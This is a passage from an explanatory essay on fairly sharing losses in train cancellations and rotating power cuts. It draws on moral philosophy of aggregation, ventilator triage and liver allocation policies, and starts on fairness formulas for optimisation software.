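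For the trains, the result depends on how strong a claim must be, relative to its strongest competitor, to count. A 4-minute loss is a tenth of a 40-minute one. If the threshold is a tenth, the 900 passengers' claims count, and their total loss of 3,600 passenger-minutes outweighs the 2,400 on the other side. If the threshold is an eighth, their claims do not count and the train runs.

Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, suggests that a claim counts if one could sympathise with the person's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. It is easy to sympathise with someone who would rather save their own arm than a stranger's life. Reasonable people will disagree about someone who would rather save 4 minutes than spare a stranger a 40-minute delay. If a passenger on the late train would miss urgent treatment, hardly anyone would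 think the 4 minutes should count. The test works best for the power cut, where two days without heat could kill and three hours usually would not.

Critics have found cases in which the rule ranks options in a circle. Suppose rescuers can save one person from death, ten from severe impairment or a hundred from mild impairment. Ten severe impairments outweigh one death, ten mild ones outweigh one severe one, and mild impairments do not count against a death. The rule then favours saving the hundred over the ten, the ten over the one, and the one over the hundred. Software that compared two options at a time and kept the preferred one could end with any of the three, depending on the order of comparison.

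Kamm and Voorhoeve reply that the presence of a dying person rightly changes the choice. It would be disrespectful to let that person die to prevent mild impairments, but not to prevent severe ones, so when all three options are available, the rescuers should save the ten. Tomlin finds this reply convincing. Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve has not solved the problems the cycle causes.

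Tomlin's own objection concerns groups whose members have different amounts at stake, as the people on almost any train or in almost any district do. Suppose a lifeboat crew can save either a hundred people from mild impairment or ten from severe impairment. Under the rule, they should save the hundred. The crew then learn that one of the hundred is dying. If a claim counts only when it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim in either group, the mild impairments no longer count. The ten severe impairments now outweigh the one death, so the crew must save the ten instead. A grid operator following the same rule could decide not to reconnect a district because someone there was dying.

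One repair is to compare each claim only with those on the other side, but Tomlin has a counterexample to this too. One side has a dying person, and the other has ten people facing severe impairment, whose claims together only just outweigh that person's. Then one person facing a mild impairment joins the dying person's side, and a billion such people join the other. The one person's claim counts because the strongest claim against it is a severe impairment, but the billion claims don't count because the strongest claim against them is a death. The one added claim can therefore tip the decision in favor of the dying person's side, even though the other side gained a billion claims of the same kind.

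Joe Horton has shown that such problems are hard to avoid, and his survey of these views (Horton 2021) finds that they struggle in cases with large numbers. Horton also found that a side can lose two separate contests but win when they are combined. The lifeboat weights produce an example. A utility can reconnect either a district with one dying person or a district with nine people facing severe impairment, and it chooses the dying person because nine severe impairments are not quite enough to outweigh a death. A neighbouring utility chooses a district with a hundred mild impairments over one with nine severe ones. If the utilities merge, and a single switch reconnects either both of the chosen districts or both of the others, the mild impairments no longer count and the eighteen severe ones outweigh the death. The merged utility therefore reconnects the two districts that were passed over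 before, although nobody's needs have changed.

Defenders of limited aggregation disagree about how much of this they have to accept. Some argue that they can avoid the worst results and tolerate the rest. In a thesis on the subject, Mann (2026) defends the approach against Tomlin and develops new versions that go beyond simple cases. Mann also answers critics who say that intuitions about headaches are unreliable because nobody can imagine billions of people. That criticism is weaker for controllers, whose choices usually involve numbers people can picture, such as 60 and 900.

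Someone writing rules today could avoid the lifeboat problem with a blunter rule, under which the operator helps the side with more lives at risk and adds up smaller losses only when the same number of lives is at risk on each side. The operator would then never turn away from a district because someone there was dying. But no number of severe injuries could outweigh a single death, a trade that limited aggregation was meant to allow.

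### Giving priority to the worse off

Parfit suggests in his essay that some judgements about large and small harms are really about who would be worst off. It seems right to save one person from blindness before saving many others from arthritis. But suppose the one person already has arthritis and the others are already blind. Few people would then insist on helping the one, although the harms to be prevented are the same as before.

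Parfit later set out what philosophers call the Priority View, which holds that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off the person who receives it. The view places no limit on adding up benefits across people, so benefits to a large enough group of better-off people can still outweigh benefits to someone worse off.

The weights needed to change the two decisions are small. Cancelling the late train delays its passengers by a total of 2,400 minutes and saves the others 3,600. If each minute lost on the late train counts for more than 1.5 times a minute lost elsewhere, the train should run. Disconnecting one district leaves its residents without power for 45,000 more home-hours than rotating the cuts does, and saves the other districts 57,000. Weighting that district's hours by 1.3 is enough to make rotating better.

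The Priority View, though, gives extra weight to people according to how badly off they are, which the length of a delay does not show. If the late train serves a wealthy suburb and the nine behind it carry cleaners to early shifts, the view could support cancelling the late train. A railway rarely knows who is aboard, but a utility can find out which districts have badly insulated homes or many residents who depend on medical equipment.

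Past losses also matter. Parfit imagines many people who spent yesterday in agony and one person who did not. Today that one person faces a day of agony, and each of the others faces a day of minor pain. Parfit argues that past pain counts when deciding who is worst off, because the comparison is between whole lives. A utility that follows this reasoning needs a record of whom it disconnected last week. Residents of a district that lost power for two days last week have a stronger claim now, even if this week's shortage would harm everyone equally.

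### Before the event and after it

A policy can look good to everyone in advance and still leave someone badly off. We can judge it ex ante, by each person's prospects before the event, or ex post, by what each person ends up with.

Suppose the railway has the same incident sixteen times, and each of the 960 passengers is equally likely to be on any train each time. A typical passenger will then be on the late train once. The table compares that passenger with someone who is always on the late train and someone who never is.

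| Minutes lost over 16 incidents | Railway always runs the late train | Railway always cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger on the late train once | 80 | 60 |
| Passenger always on the late train | 320 | 960 |
| Passenger never on the late train | 64 | 0 |

If nobody knows in advance who will be on the late train, cancelling it improves everyone's prospects, as long as an hour's wait is no worse than 80 minutes of short delays. Each cancellation still makes 60 people wait an hour.

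Taurek accepted an argument of this kind. Pomona College's *Do Numbers Count?* (2021) describes a version in which the residents of an island buy a boat together in case the volcano erupts. If they move about unpredictably, and 80 of them are at one end and 20 at the other when it erupts, each had an 80 per cent chance of being in the larger group. It makes sense for them to agree in advance that the captain will go to the larger group, and that agreement gives the captain a reason to do so. Without an agreement, Taurek would still toss a coin.

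The example suits a railway or a grid better than the drug case does, because the users pay for the network together. But few of them have agreed to a rule for emergencies. One question in the college's notes is whether it would be enough that everyone would have agreed if asked. Hypothetical agreement is a weaker reason than real consent, and it depends entirely on whether people's chances were equal.

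Johann Frick has defended a version of Scanlon's approach that compares people's prospects instead of their eventual losses. On this version, the railway owes each passenger a policy that it can justify given the risks that passenger faced. The critics' best reply is that someone is certain from the start to spend an hour on the platform, or two days in the cold, even if no one yet knows who.

The criticism is strongest when the operator can still change who loses service. Suppose the utility draws lots and disconnects one district. After 12 hours, it can tell residents that they had the same chance as everyone else, but it can also reconnect them and disconnect another district. The utility can justify starting with them by pointing to the draw, but it needs another reason to leave them without power for another 36 hours. The criticism is weaker for a cancelled train, since the railway usually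 cannot reinstate it.

An equal chance of being cut off also does not justify a gamble that people would have good reason to refuse. If one district in 20 is cut off for 48 hours, each household loses 2.4 hours on average, less than the 3 hours it loses under rotation. But a household with a newborn baby, for whom a long outage is more dangerous, might well prefer a certain 3 hours to a 5 per cent chance of two days without heat.

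### When chances are not equal

On a real network, the assumption of equal chances fails. Where people live and when they travel largely determine which train they take, so a rule of cancelling the emptiest train will repeatedly affect people at quiet stations. Whether a feeder serves critical sites can determine whether its homes are ever included in rotating outages, as it did in Texas in 2021. In each case the operator can predict who will lose service, even if the rule does not specify them.

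A passenger who is always on the late train loses 960 minutes over the sixteen incidents if the railway cancels that train each time, three times as much as if the train runs, and has no gain on other days to make up for the loss. On the island, twenty people who always live at the far end would have no reason to agree to the captain's rule.

*Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons* explains why it matters, even when the averages are the same, whether a risk of a burden and a chance of a greater benefit fall to the same person. One person may reasonably accept the risk in return for the chance. If one person faces only the risk and another gets only the chance, nobody is making that trade, and an egalitarian can object on behalf of the person who faces the risk.

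People may also disagree about the chances. In a handbook chapter on judging welfare under uncertainty, Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that society can both respect people's prospects and judge results consistently when the probabilities are known, but that these two aims conflict when they are not. Before a storm, nobody knows the probability that a given feeder will be cut off, and the utility and the residents may estimate it very differently. A utility that relies on equal chances should therefore publish its list of feeders and the order of disconnection, so that residents can check whether they are in the same position as everyone else.

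### Drawing lots

If equal chances matter, an operator could create them with a lottery. In the most influential account of why that can be fair, the philosopher John Broome argues that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the only way to satisfy the claims equally is to give it to neither, which helps nobody. A lottery gives each the same chance, which is an imperfect substitute for equal shares but fairer than simply picking one. Broome also thinks the good achieved can outweigh fairness. Tossing a coin between saving one person and saving five would save three lives on average, two fewer than saving the five, and he judges that loss too great.

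When two equally full trains need a track that only one can use, a lottery gives both groups a chance without increasing the total loss. Parfit agrees that tossing a coin has some benefit in such a case. In the ten-train example, a toss between running and cancelling would average 4,200 passenger-minutes, 600 more than always cancelling. It would also give the two groups equal chances despite their unequal claims, so it is not clearly fair.

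Broome's reasoning favours rotating the power cut over drawing lots, because hours of electricity, unlike a kidney, can be shared. A lottery for the whole 48-hour cut would give districts equal chances when the utility could give them equal hours. Cancellations can also be shared over a year. The railway cannot divide one train among 960 people, but it can record which services it has cancelled and choose different ones next time.

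Parfit also warned that lotteries do not remove bad luck. Having one's claim outweighed is a misfortune, and a coin toss can only move it to someone else.

### Withdrawing a service

An operator that cancels a train or disconnects a home takes away something that people expected to have, whereas the arguments so far treat it as deciding whether to help the people on the late train or the people behind it. The difference matters because many philosophers think that doing harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent it. Tomlin points out that this is a separate question from whether losses add up. Someone can believe that enough headaches outweigh a death and still deny that anyone may kill to cure the headaches.

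It is unclear whether a power cut counts as doing harm. The utility is withdrawing its own supply, and a person who stops helping usually does less wrong than one who attacks. But a household on the grid cannot buy from another network, and it may have no other heating because the utility agreed to supply it. The utility encouraged that dependence, so it cannot treat the cut as simply ending a favour.

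A promise gives the passengers on the late train a real complaint, but it does not settle the matter, because the railway made promises to everyone else too. Lang and Lawlor imagine a person who has made six equally important promises to six people and can keep either five of them or only the sixth. Keeping the five is reasonable, although the person still has an obligation to the sixth. The railway's case is harder because it would break its promises to different degrees. Running the late train breaks the timetable slightly for 900 people, while cancelling it fails 60 people badly.

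Passengers who learn of a cancellation the day before have relied less on the promised train than those already on the platform, so a railway has a moral reason to cancel early, whether or not the cancellation counts in its statistics.

A related worry is that the operator uses some people as a means to help others. A rough test is whether the plan would still work if those people were not there. Cancelling the train would free the track just as well if nobody had booked, so the 60 passengers' wait is a side effect that contributes nothing to the others' gain.

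Load shedding is less simple, because it works only if the homes on the line stop using electricity. But the other customers gain nothing from the presence of these homes, since the shortage would have been smaller without them. The utility is refusing the residents' demand on a shared supply, not exploiting them. It would be exploiting them if it left a district in the dark to put pressure on a regulator, because that plan would depend on their suffering.

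Taurek imagined five people asking David to pay his share of a rescue service that would always save them first, which would be unfair. Parfit replied that the five should pay David's share. On a grid, that would mean lower bills for customers whose feeders the utility plans to cut first, paid for by the customers it plans to protect. A discount is fair compensation for inconvenience, but it would not justify exposing a household to two days of dangerous cold.

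### Common ground

Most of these theories treat a minor delay differently from a threat to life, but for different reasons. On Scanlon's and Voorhoeve's accounts, no number of 4-minute delays could outweigh a death. A utilitarian has to accept that some very large number would. If a 4-minute delay costs a passenger 70 pence and a life is valued at £2 million, it takes almost three million delayed passengers to outweigh one death, far more than a single late train holds up. Taurek is the exception, since on Parfit's reading he allows a rescuer to save one stranger's arm rather than another's life. A controller can therefore treat danger to life as a constraint and keep minutes of delay in the objective without settling which theory is right.

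The theories also give reasons to worry about a loss that always falls on the same people. For a utilitarian, repeated losses do growing harm, because someone who is late every week may lose a job. For Parfit, people who have already suffered have a stronger claim to relief. On Broome's account, the operator keeps leaving the same claims unsatisfied when it could share the shortfall. The argument from equal chances no longer applies either, because a policy that saves passengers time over a year when different people are stranded each time does not do so for people who take the same late train every evening and are always the ones stranded.

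## Deciding who is exempt and who comes first: lessons from triage

A controller that treats danger to life as a constraint must identify whose lives a cut would endanger. It also needs an order of priority for when it cannot protect everyone. Hospitals faced both problems in the spring of 2020, when they feared running out of ventilators, and they wrote rules within weeks. Disability groups, researchers and civil rights officials then found faults in several of these rules, and some of those faults could easily recur on a grid or a railway.

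### A ventilator policy, step by step

*Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* (White and Lo, 2020) sets out in full a model policy from the University of Pittsburgh that many American hospitals were adopting in late March 2020. The policy takes effect only when a regional authority has declared an emergency and intensive care is full or about to be. It then covers everyone who would normally qualify for intensive care, including patients whose illness is unrelated to the pandemic.

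A triage officer, usually an experienced intensive care or emergency doctor, makes the decision instead of the patient's own doctor. The officer scores each new patient, ideally within 90 minutes. The score is the sum of points for the patient's chance of leaving hospital alive and points for other serious illnesses.

| Points | Organ failure (SOFA score) | Other illnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | None that greatly shortens life |
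| 1 | Below 6 | – |
| 2 | 6 to 8 | Major illness, such as moderate Alzheimer's disease |
| 3 | 9 to 11 | – |
| 4 | 12 or more | Illness likely to cause death within a year |

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) gives up to 4 points for the failure of each of six organ systems, such as the lungs and the kidneys, for a total of 0 to 24. A patient with a SOFA score of 7 and moderate Alzheimer's disease gets 2 triage points for each, or 4 in total. Patients with fewer triage points come first.

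Hospitals can rank patients by points or sort them into a red group (1 to 3 points), an orange group (4 or 5) and a yellow group (6 to 8). At least twice a day, hospital leaders and triage officers decide how many groups the ventilator supply will cover. When ventilators are very scarce, it may cover only the red group.

If there are too few for everyone in a group, younger patients come first, in the age bands 12 to 40, 41 to 60, 61 to 75 and over 75. The policy also recommends priority for people vital to acute care. Remaining ties go to the patient with fewer points, and a lottery settles any that are left.

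The order of these steps matters more than "tie-break" suggests. In a hospital that uses the colour groups, a 40-year-old with 3 points gets a ventilator ahead of a 41-year-old with 1 point, because age comes before points. Those two patients can have very different chances of survival. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, found that about a quarter of intensive care patients with SOFA scores of 9 to 11 died in hospital, compared with fewer than 4 per cent of those with scores below 6.

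Patients receive ventilators for a trial of limited length. The triage team reassesses them at intervals, and those who are improving keep the ventilator. If a patient has become much worse and others are waiting, the team withdraws the ventilator and the patient receives comfort care. Without this step, patients who arrived early could keep ventilators indefinitely even if they had almost no chance of surviving.

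Patients and families can appeal a decision but not the policy itself. They can appeal a first decision only by arguing that the team miscalculated the score or misapplied a tie-break, and the team checks the calculation on the spot. A decision to withdraw a ventilator gets a fuller review by a committee of at least three people from outside both the triage team and the patient's care team.

### Why the sickest do not come first

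Emanuel, Persad and colleagues make the main ethical case for rules of this kind in *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (2020). They identify four values in earlier proposals: getting the most benefit from the supply, treating people equally, rewarding those who help others, and giving priority to the worst off. They argue that no single value is enough, but that benefit should weigh most in a pandemic, so patients who are likely to recover only if treated come before those likely to die anyway or to recover without treatment.

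Emanuel and colleagues reject first come, first served for ventilators. It suits kidney transplants, because patients can survive a long wait. With ventilators it would favour people who live near a hospital and penalise those who fell ill late because they had followed public health advice. Emanuel and colleagues would use a lottery only among patients with similar chances, and would treat the sickest first only where that also does the most good.

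They also give priority to health workers, who take risks for others and may be able to save more lives once they recover. They concede that a doctor who needs a ventilator may not return to work in time. New York's guidelines reject that priority and also rule out advanced age as a criterion, according to *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*.

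How much weight to give to years of life is harder to settle. White and Lo's *A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds* (2020) argues that counting survivors is not enough, because many people would rather save a patient who would lose 40 years of life than one who will die of a chronic illness within a few years. Their policy therefore gives an illness likely to kill within a year as many points as the worst organ failure. Emanuel and colleagues consider length of life only when choosing between patients with similar chances of survival.

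Simulations show how much the choice of triage rule can matter. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* applied five proposed protocols to 3,707 admissions for ventilation in a New York hospital system. With one bed for every two patients, ranking by age band saved about 29 lives and 3,400 years of life per thousand patients. New York's guidelines, which ignore age, saved about 13 lives and 416 years, and Maryland's saved even fewer lives. These patients had COVID-era illnesses, so the gap might be smaller in an emergency less dangerous to old people.

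A lottery can do badly for a different reason. The lottery in *Simulating crisis triage* reassigns ventilators every day. If there are enough for half the patients each day, someone who needs ventilation for ten days in a row has about one chance in a thousand of winning every draw.

### Alabama's old criteria

White and Lo objected to rules that excluded whole categories of patients, such as people with severe lung disease or severe cognitive impairment. Such rules judge some patients, but not others, by their long-term prognosis. They also suggest to the excluded patients that their lives are not worth saving. And they are unnecessary, because a hospital can keep everyone eligible and go as far down the ranking as supply allows.

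Alabama had a rule of this kind. According to the US health department's announcement *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020), disability groups complained that criteria from 2010 allowed hospitals to deny ventilators to people with "profound mental retardation" or "moderate to severe dementia". The criteria also appeared to allow exclusion by age. *Alabama Withdraws Discriminatory Ventilator Rationing Policy* (2020), by the Center for Public Representation, one of the complainants, goes further and describes the policy as an order to hospitals.

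The department's civil rights office settled the case on 8 April 2020, within days of contacting the state. Alabama agreed to take down the criteria, state publicly that they were not in effect, and leave similar exclusions and age cut-offs out of future guidelines. The office closed the case without finding the state liable. It did not object to triage itself, and its director encouraged states to adopt clear policies that complied with the law.

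Alabama had issued new guidelines in February, but the old criteria remained on some state web pages, and it was unclear whether hospitals could still apply them. A utility could make the same mistake if its software kept an outdated list of exempt feeders after managers had approved a new one.

Removing exclusions did not end the complaints. In March 2020 Pennsylvania endorsed an approach like White and Lo's, without categorical exclusions, but it too revised its guidelines in April to resolve a civil rights complaint. The Network for Public Health Law's *Legal Issues Underlying Key Decisions Regarding Scarce Resources* (2021) also lists a settlement with Tennessee and federal help for Arizona in rewriting its standards.

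The 2021 version of the Pittsburgh policy, *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency*, drops the lists of example illnesses because triage teams might apply them as blanket judgements. Only patients whom doctors expect to die within a year now get extra points for poor long-term prognosis, so someone likely to live three more years has the same priority as someone likely to live thirty, other things being equal. This avoids penalising people whose disability or poverty has shortened their lives, but it leaves out most of the extra years of life that White and Lo had wanted to count.

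### A score that misjudged Black patients

A triage score can be unfair even if it doesn't use a forbidden category such as race. Miller and colleagues tested SOFA on 111,885 intensive care stays by 95,549 patients in 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. About 15 per cent of the stays were by Black patients and the rest by white patients. Median scores were the same in both groups, but Black patients were slightly less likely to die than white patients with the same score. One source of the error was the kidney component, which relies on creatinine, a substance in the blood whose average level is higher in Black patients than in white patients with equally healthy kidneys.

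Under the Pittsburgh bands, if a severe shortage left ventilators only for patients with scores below 6, the hospital would turn away 33 per cent of Black patients and 32 per cent of white patients. Comparing those rates alone would miss a difference in deaths. Among patients who would get treatment, 2.7 per cent of Black patients died, compared with 3.8 per cent of white patients, so the cut-off was stricter for Black patients. Miller and colleagues found that it would have to rise by 2 points for Black patients to make the risk of death equal in both groups. They estimated that the unadjusted cut-off wrongly lowered the priority of up to 15.6 per cent of Black patients, nearly half of the Black patients the hospital would turn away.

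The estimate may be too high. It is based on average deaths among everyone admitted, whereas a hospital trying to save the most lives would compare patients close to the cut-off, where the evidence of a gap is weaker. Black patients were also almost eight years younger on average, although a small gap remained after adjustment for age, other illnesses and diagnosis.

The data also predate COVID-19, but studies of pandemic patients found similar patterns. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* found that, among 2,320 COVID-19 patients in a Connecticut hospital system, Black patients had greater odds of a SOFA score of 6 or more. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* also found higher scores for Black patients, but no significant difference in deaths.

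Replacing SOFA is not simple. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* compared it with two other scores and found that all three predicted too many deaths, especially for Black and Hispanic patients. Adding age helps. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, a study of 7,660 patients at 22 hospitals, compared predicted and actual deaths in a group of patients set aside for testing:

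| Group | Died | SOFA alone predicted | SOFA with age predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 14.5% | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| Black | 12.0% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Hispanic | 8.9% | 13.2% | 11.9% |

Age improves the prediction in every row, but the combined score still overestimates the danger to Hispanic patients by a third. Using age to predict survival also differs from a blanket age cut-off, though a hospital would have to show that it assessed each patient individually.

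The 2021 Pittsburgh policy recommends LAPS2, a score that appears more accurate and errs less for minority patients. The policy also takes a point off for patients whose address is in one of the most deprived neighbourhoods. An address is only a rough guide to a person's circumstances, but looking it up takes under a minute and avoids the legal problems of using race.

More basically, these scores may not rank individuals well enough for life-and-death decisions. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied two guidelines to the same patients. One put 4.3 per cent of admissions in the lowest priority group and the other 8.9 per cent, and the two groups contained substantially different people. In 2026, *Proposed intensive care unit triage models lack predictive validity for hospital mortality* studied a cohort of intensive care patients and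 reached the conclusion in its title. When a score is this uncertain, a hospital has good reason to use broad groups and a lottery within them, so that a one-point difference does not decide who lives.

### Five years of benefit

The UK has used an algorithm to allocate donated livers since 2018, so it has been tested for longer than the ventilator rules, most of which hospitals never had to use for long. The scheme aims to gain more years of life from each liver and reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*. The Transplant Benefit Score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe two statistical models, one estimating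 survival on the waiting list and the other survival after a transplant. The score is roughly the estimated survival after a transplant minus the estimated survival on the waiting list.

The models count only the next five years of survival, so they can rank a patient who would gain fewer years overall above one who would gain more. Suppose a 35-year-old would live 2 years without a transplant and 35 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 6 months without one and 12 years with one. The younger patient would gain 33 years and the older one 11.5. Within the five-year limit, the younger patient gains 3 years and the older one 4.5, so the older patient comes first.

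Real patients show the same pattern. Modelling based on 1,808 people assessed for a transplant in Edinburgh compared patients aged 60 or over with patients aged 25 to 49 whose liver disease was equally severe on three standard measures.

| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival after a transplant, up to five years | 1,573 | 1,599 |
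| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Survival after a transplant is almost the same for younger and older patients over a period as short as five years (1,826 days), so the score depends almost entirely on how soon the patient is likely to die without a new liver. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer even though their disease was too mild to meet the usual minimum for a transplant, while many younger patients needed very severe disease to score that high. AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* quotes a Birmingham liver specialist's remark in the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough, however ill. The Edinburgh figures suggest this is a slight exaggeration.

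The score achieved part of its aim. Short-term deaths on the waiting list fell, and the death rate became similar at all ages. Some of that gain came from giving older people livers that would have gone to younger patients. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), clinicians called some of the results implausible and argued that doctors and patients should be able to see why an algorithm produces them.

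Corrections have been slow. NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the models in October 2022 and removed the effect of being in hospital from part of the score in May 2023, according to its *NLOS 90 month monitoring report*. Neither change extended the five-year horizon. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient charities pointed out that the horizon was set only because longer records did not exist when the scheme began. They asked for more weight on later years now that those records are available. A review committee finished its work by December 2025. Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the changes will be led by Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the 2023 critique with others. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, published in July 2026, still describes the benefit score as part of the scheme.

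SBB once added a flat 30 minutes for each passenger on a cancelled train. This had a similar effect, because it understated the loss on lines with few trains.

### Holding some ventilators back

A points system has to combine every value into a single number, which makes it difficult to give one group a little priority. If health workers always came first, they might take every ventilator in a hospital where many staff were ill, but if they came first only in ties, the priority might help almost nobody. The economists Parag Pathak, Tayfun Sönmez, Utku Ünver and Bumin Yenmez proposed dividing the supply instead. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) traces the idea to the question of how hospitals were applying principles like those of Emanuel and colleagues.

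In a reserve system, a hospital sets aside some ventilators for a specific group and allocates the rest among everyone. *Efficient, Fair, and Incentive-Compatible Healthcare Rationing* (2021) explains that each part can have its own ranking, so one part could rank patients by expected survival and another by lottery.

Suppose 16 patients need ventilators and the hospital has 10. It ranks the patients from 1 (most likely to survive) to 16. Patients 3, 6, 9, 12 and 14 come from deprived neighbourhoods, and the hospital reserves three ventilators for that group.

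| Rule | Patients who get a ventilator | From deprived neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 1 to 10 | 3 |
| Reserve filled first, then the other seven | 1 to 10 | 3 |
| Seven open places filled first, then the reserve | 1 to 7, 9, 12, 14 | 5 |

If the hospital fills the reserve first, patients 3, 6 and 9 get the reserved ventilators and the seven best-ranked of the other patients get the rest. The same ten patients would get ventilators if there were no reserve. If the hospital allocates the unreserved ventilators first, patients 3 and 6 get two of those and the reserve goes to patients 9, 12 and 14, which leaves patients 8 and 10 without ventilators.

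If a hospital reserves three of ten places for a group, filling those places first guarantees the group at least three. This changes the outcome only if fewer than three members would have won places without the reserve. Filling the reserved places last gives the group three places in addition to any it wins in open competition for the other seven. A hospital could therefore announce a 30 per cent reserve and determine whether it has any effect by choosing the order.

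Miller and colleagues point out that a community with more sick people needs more ventilators, which even a perfectly accurate ranking of individuals does not take into account. A reserve can address this problem.

A utility could limit exemptions in the same way. It could set aside a fixed share of demand for exempt feeders and divide that share among hospitals, gas plants, water pumping and homes with medical equipment, rather than adding sites to a protected list one by one. A new site would then have to replace a less important one, and ordinary households would not have longer cuts with each new exemption.

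### What a feeder or a train cannot tell the controller

Triage teams rank individuals using blood tests and examinations, but a utility switches off everyone on a feeder together. One feeder may supply a patient on home oxygen, a student and an empty flat. Trains also carry people with different needs. A rule that prioritises whole feeders or trains by their neediest person therefore also protects everyone else on them.

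The order of priority in a power cut can also be the reverse of that in triage. Severe illness lowers a patient's claim to a ventilator if the patient would probably die even with it, but it strengthens the same person's claim to electricity, because frail people have the most to lose from a cold night. A utility should therefore not copy a triage score, though it can copy parts of the procedure.

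One lesson from triage is to keep everyone eligible and set the cut-off by the available supply. A list that ranks protected sites in tiers, like Lincoln's, applies this approach to exemptions.

The second is to test predictions against results for each group. Software that forecasts how many people are waiting at each station may undercount them where many passengers use paper tickets or travel free. A controller using these forecasts would then skip those stations too readily. As with SOFA, comparing how many trains each district lost might not reveal the problem, because the error is in the estimated number of passengers affected.

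Separating the official who decides from people with a stake in the result also applies to railways and power grids, but the conflict of interest is different. Hospitals do it so that doctors don't have to choose against their own patients. A railway has to keep managers whose pay depends on the punctuality rate from deciding cancellations, and a utility has to keep the staff who look after its largest customers from deciding who is exempt.

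Appeals need more adaptation, because relays act within seconds and leave no time to appeal before the power goes off. Residents and institutions can challenge the list of protected feeders beforehand, mainly to correct mistakes. Once a cut has lasted a few hours, there is also time to appeal to an official who can order a reconnection or send a generator. The Pittsburgh policy gives its fuller review to patients who stand to lose a ventilator they already have, and a household whose power has not come back on time is in a similar position.

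### Homes with medical equipment

The 2021 Pittsburgh policy forbids hospitals to take a ventilator from a patient who already uses one at home and give it to somebody else. A power cut that outlasts the ventilator's battery also leaves such a patient without a working machine, though no triage team has examined them. Interrupted oxygen and dialysis contributed to some of the deaths in Texas in 2021.

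Some registers identify households that are especially vulnerable to power cuts. British energy suppliers and network companies keep a Priority Services Register, and households on it get notice of planned cuts and extra help in an emergency. Texas has a special status for customers who need an electric medical device to stay alive, but neither scheme guarantees that the power stays on.

Exempting every registered household would rarely work. Suppose one household in 200 depends on powered equipment and these households are evenly scattered. A feeder with 1,000 homes would have five on average, and fewer than one feeder in a hundred would have none, so exempting every feeder that has one would leave the utility almost nothing to cut. With switches that control 50 homes at a time, like those Austin installed after the storm, 78 per cent of the blocks would have no such household. The utility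 could exempt the other 22 per cent, although everyone else would have longer cuts.

Limiting the length of each cut burdens other customers less than granting exemptions. If the shortest-lived batteries on the register last four hours, the utility could restore power to those blocks after three. Batteries would need time to recharge before the next cut. When the shortage is too severe for rotating cuts, staff would have to deliver batteries or take people somewhere with power. They would need names and addresses, which a list of exempt feeders does not contain.

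A register can also miss more people in some groups than in others. People have to know it exists and apply, which may be harder for those who depend on medical equipment but speak little of the local language or move often. A utility could ask the companies that supply home ventilators and oxygen how many patients they serve in each district and compare that number with its own. Counts by district would show where the register is missing people without revealing anyone's medical details.

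### Passengers who cannot take the bus

When a railway replaces a cancelled train with a bus, the controller may record a 20-minute delay for each of the 60 passengers. But a wheelchair user cannot travel at all if the bus has steps, and someone who needs a toilet on board may be unable to travel too. The total delay counts each of these lost journeys as only 20 minutes.

Instead of exempting the train, the railway can require the controller either to confirm that each passenger has a vehicle they can use before it recommends the cancellation, or to leave the decision to a person. Bookings for assistance identify some of the passengers who need such a vehicle, usually few enough that the railway can arrange an accessible taxi for each.

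That count leaves out passengers who turn up without booking, just as the utility's leaves out unregistered households. The railway could help these passengers by keeping some accessible vehicles in reserve at its main stations instead of sending them all out for people who booked. The controller should also calculate waiting times separately for wheelchair users, because they have to wait for a later train if the wheelchair spaces on the next one are taken, even if dozens of ordinary seats are free.

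## Writing the rule into the optimiser

Some protections are easy to write as constraints, such as a ban on cancelling a train when a wheelchair user has no other way to travel. Sharing a loss among hundreds of people is harder, because designers need a formula that turns many unequal losses into a score or a limit. No definition of fairness is universally accepted, according to *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (2022), and designers can put a measure of it in either the objective function or the constraints. In the objective, the measure sets a rate at which the software trades fairness against total loss, while a constraint allows no such trade.

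### The main formulas

Suppose a plan affects n people, and Lᵢ is the loss of person i, in minutes of delay or hours without power. The plain sum is

L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ

A weighted sum multiplies each loss by a weight w, which the designers choose for each person or group:

w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

An hour without power counts double for homes with medical equipment if they have a weight of 2 and all other homes have a weight of 1. Weights set priorities between people but do not limit how much any one person can lose.

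To make a long loss count for more than its length, designers can raise each loss to a power p greater than 1:

L₁ᵖ + L₂ᵖ + … + Lₙᵖ

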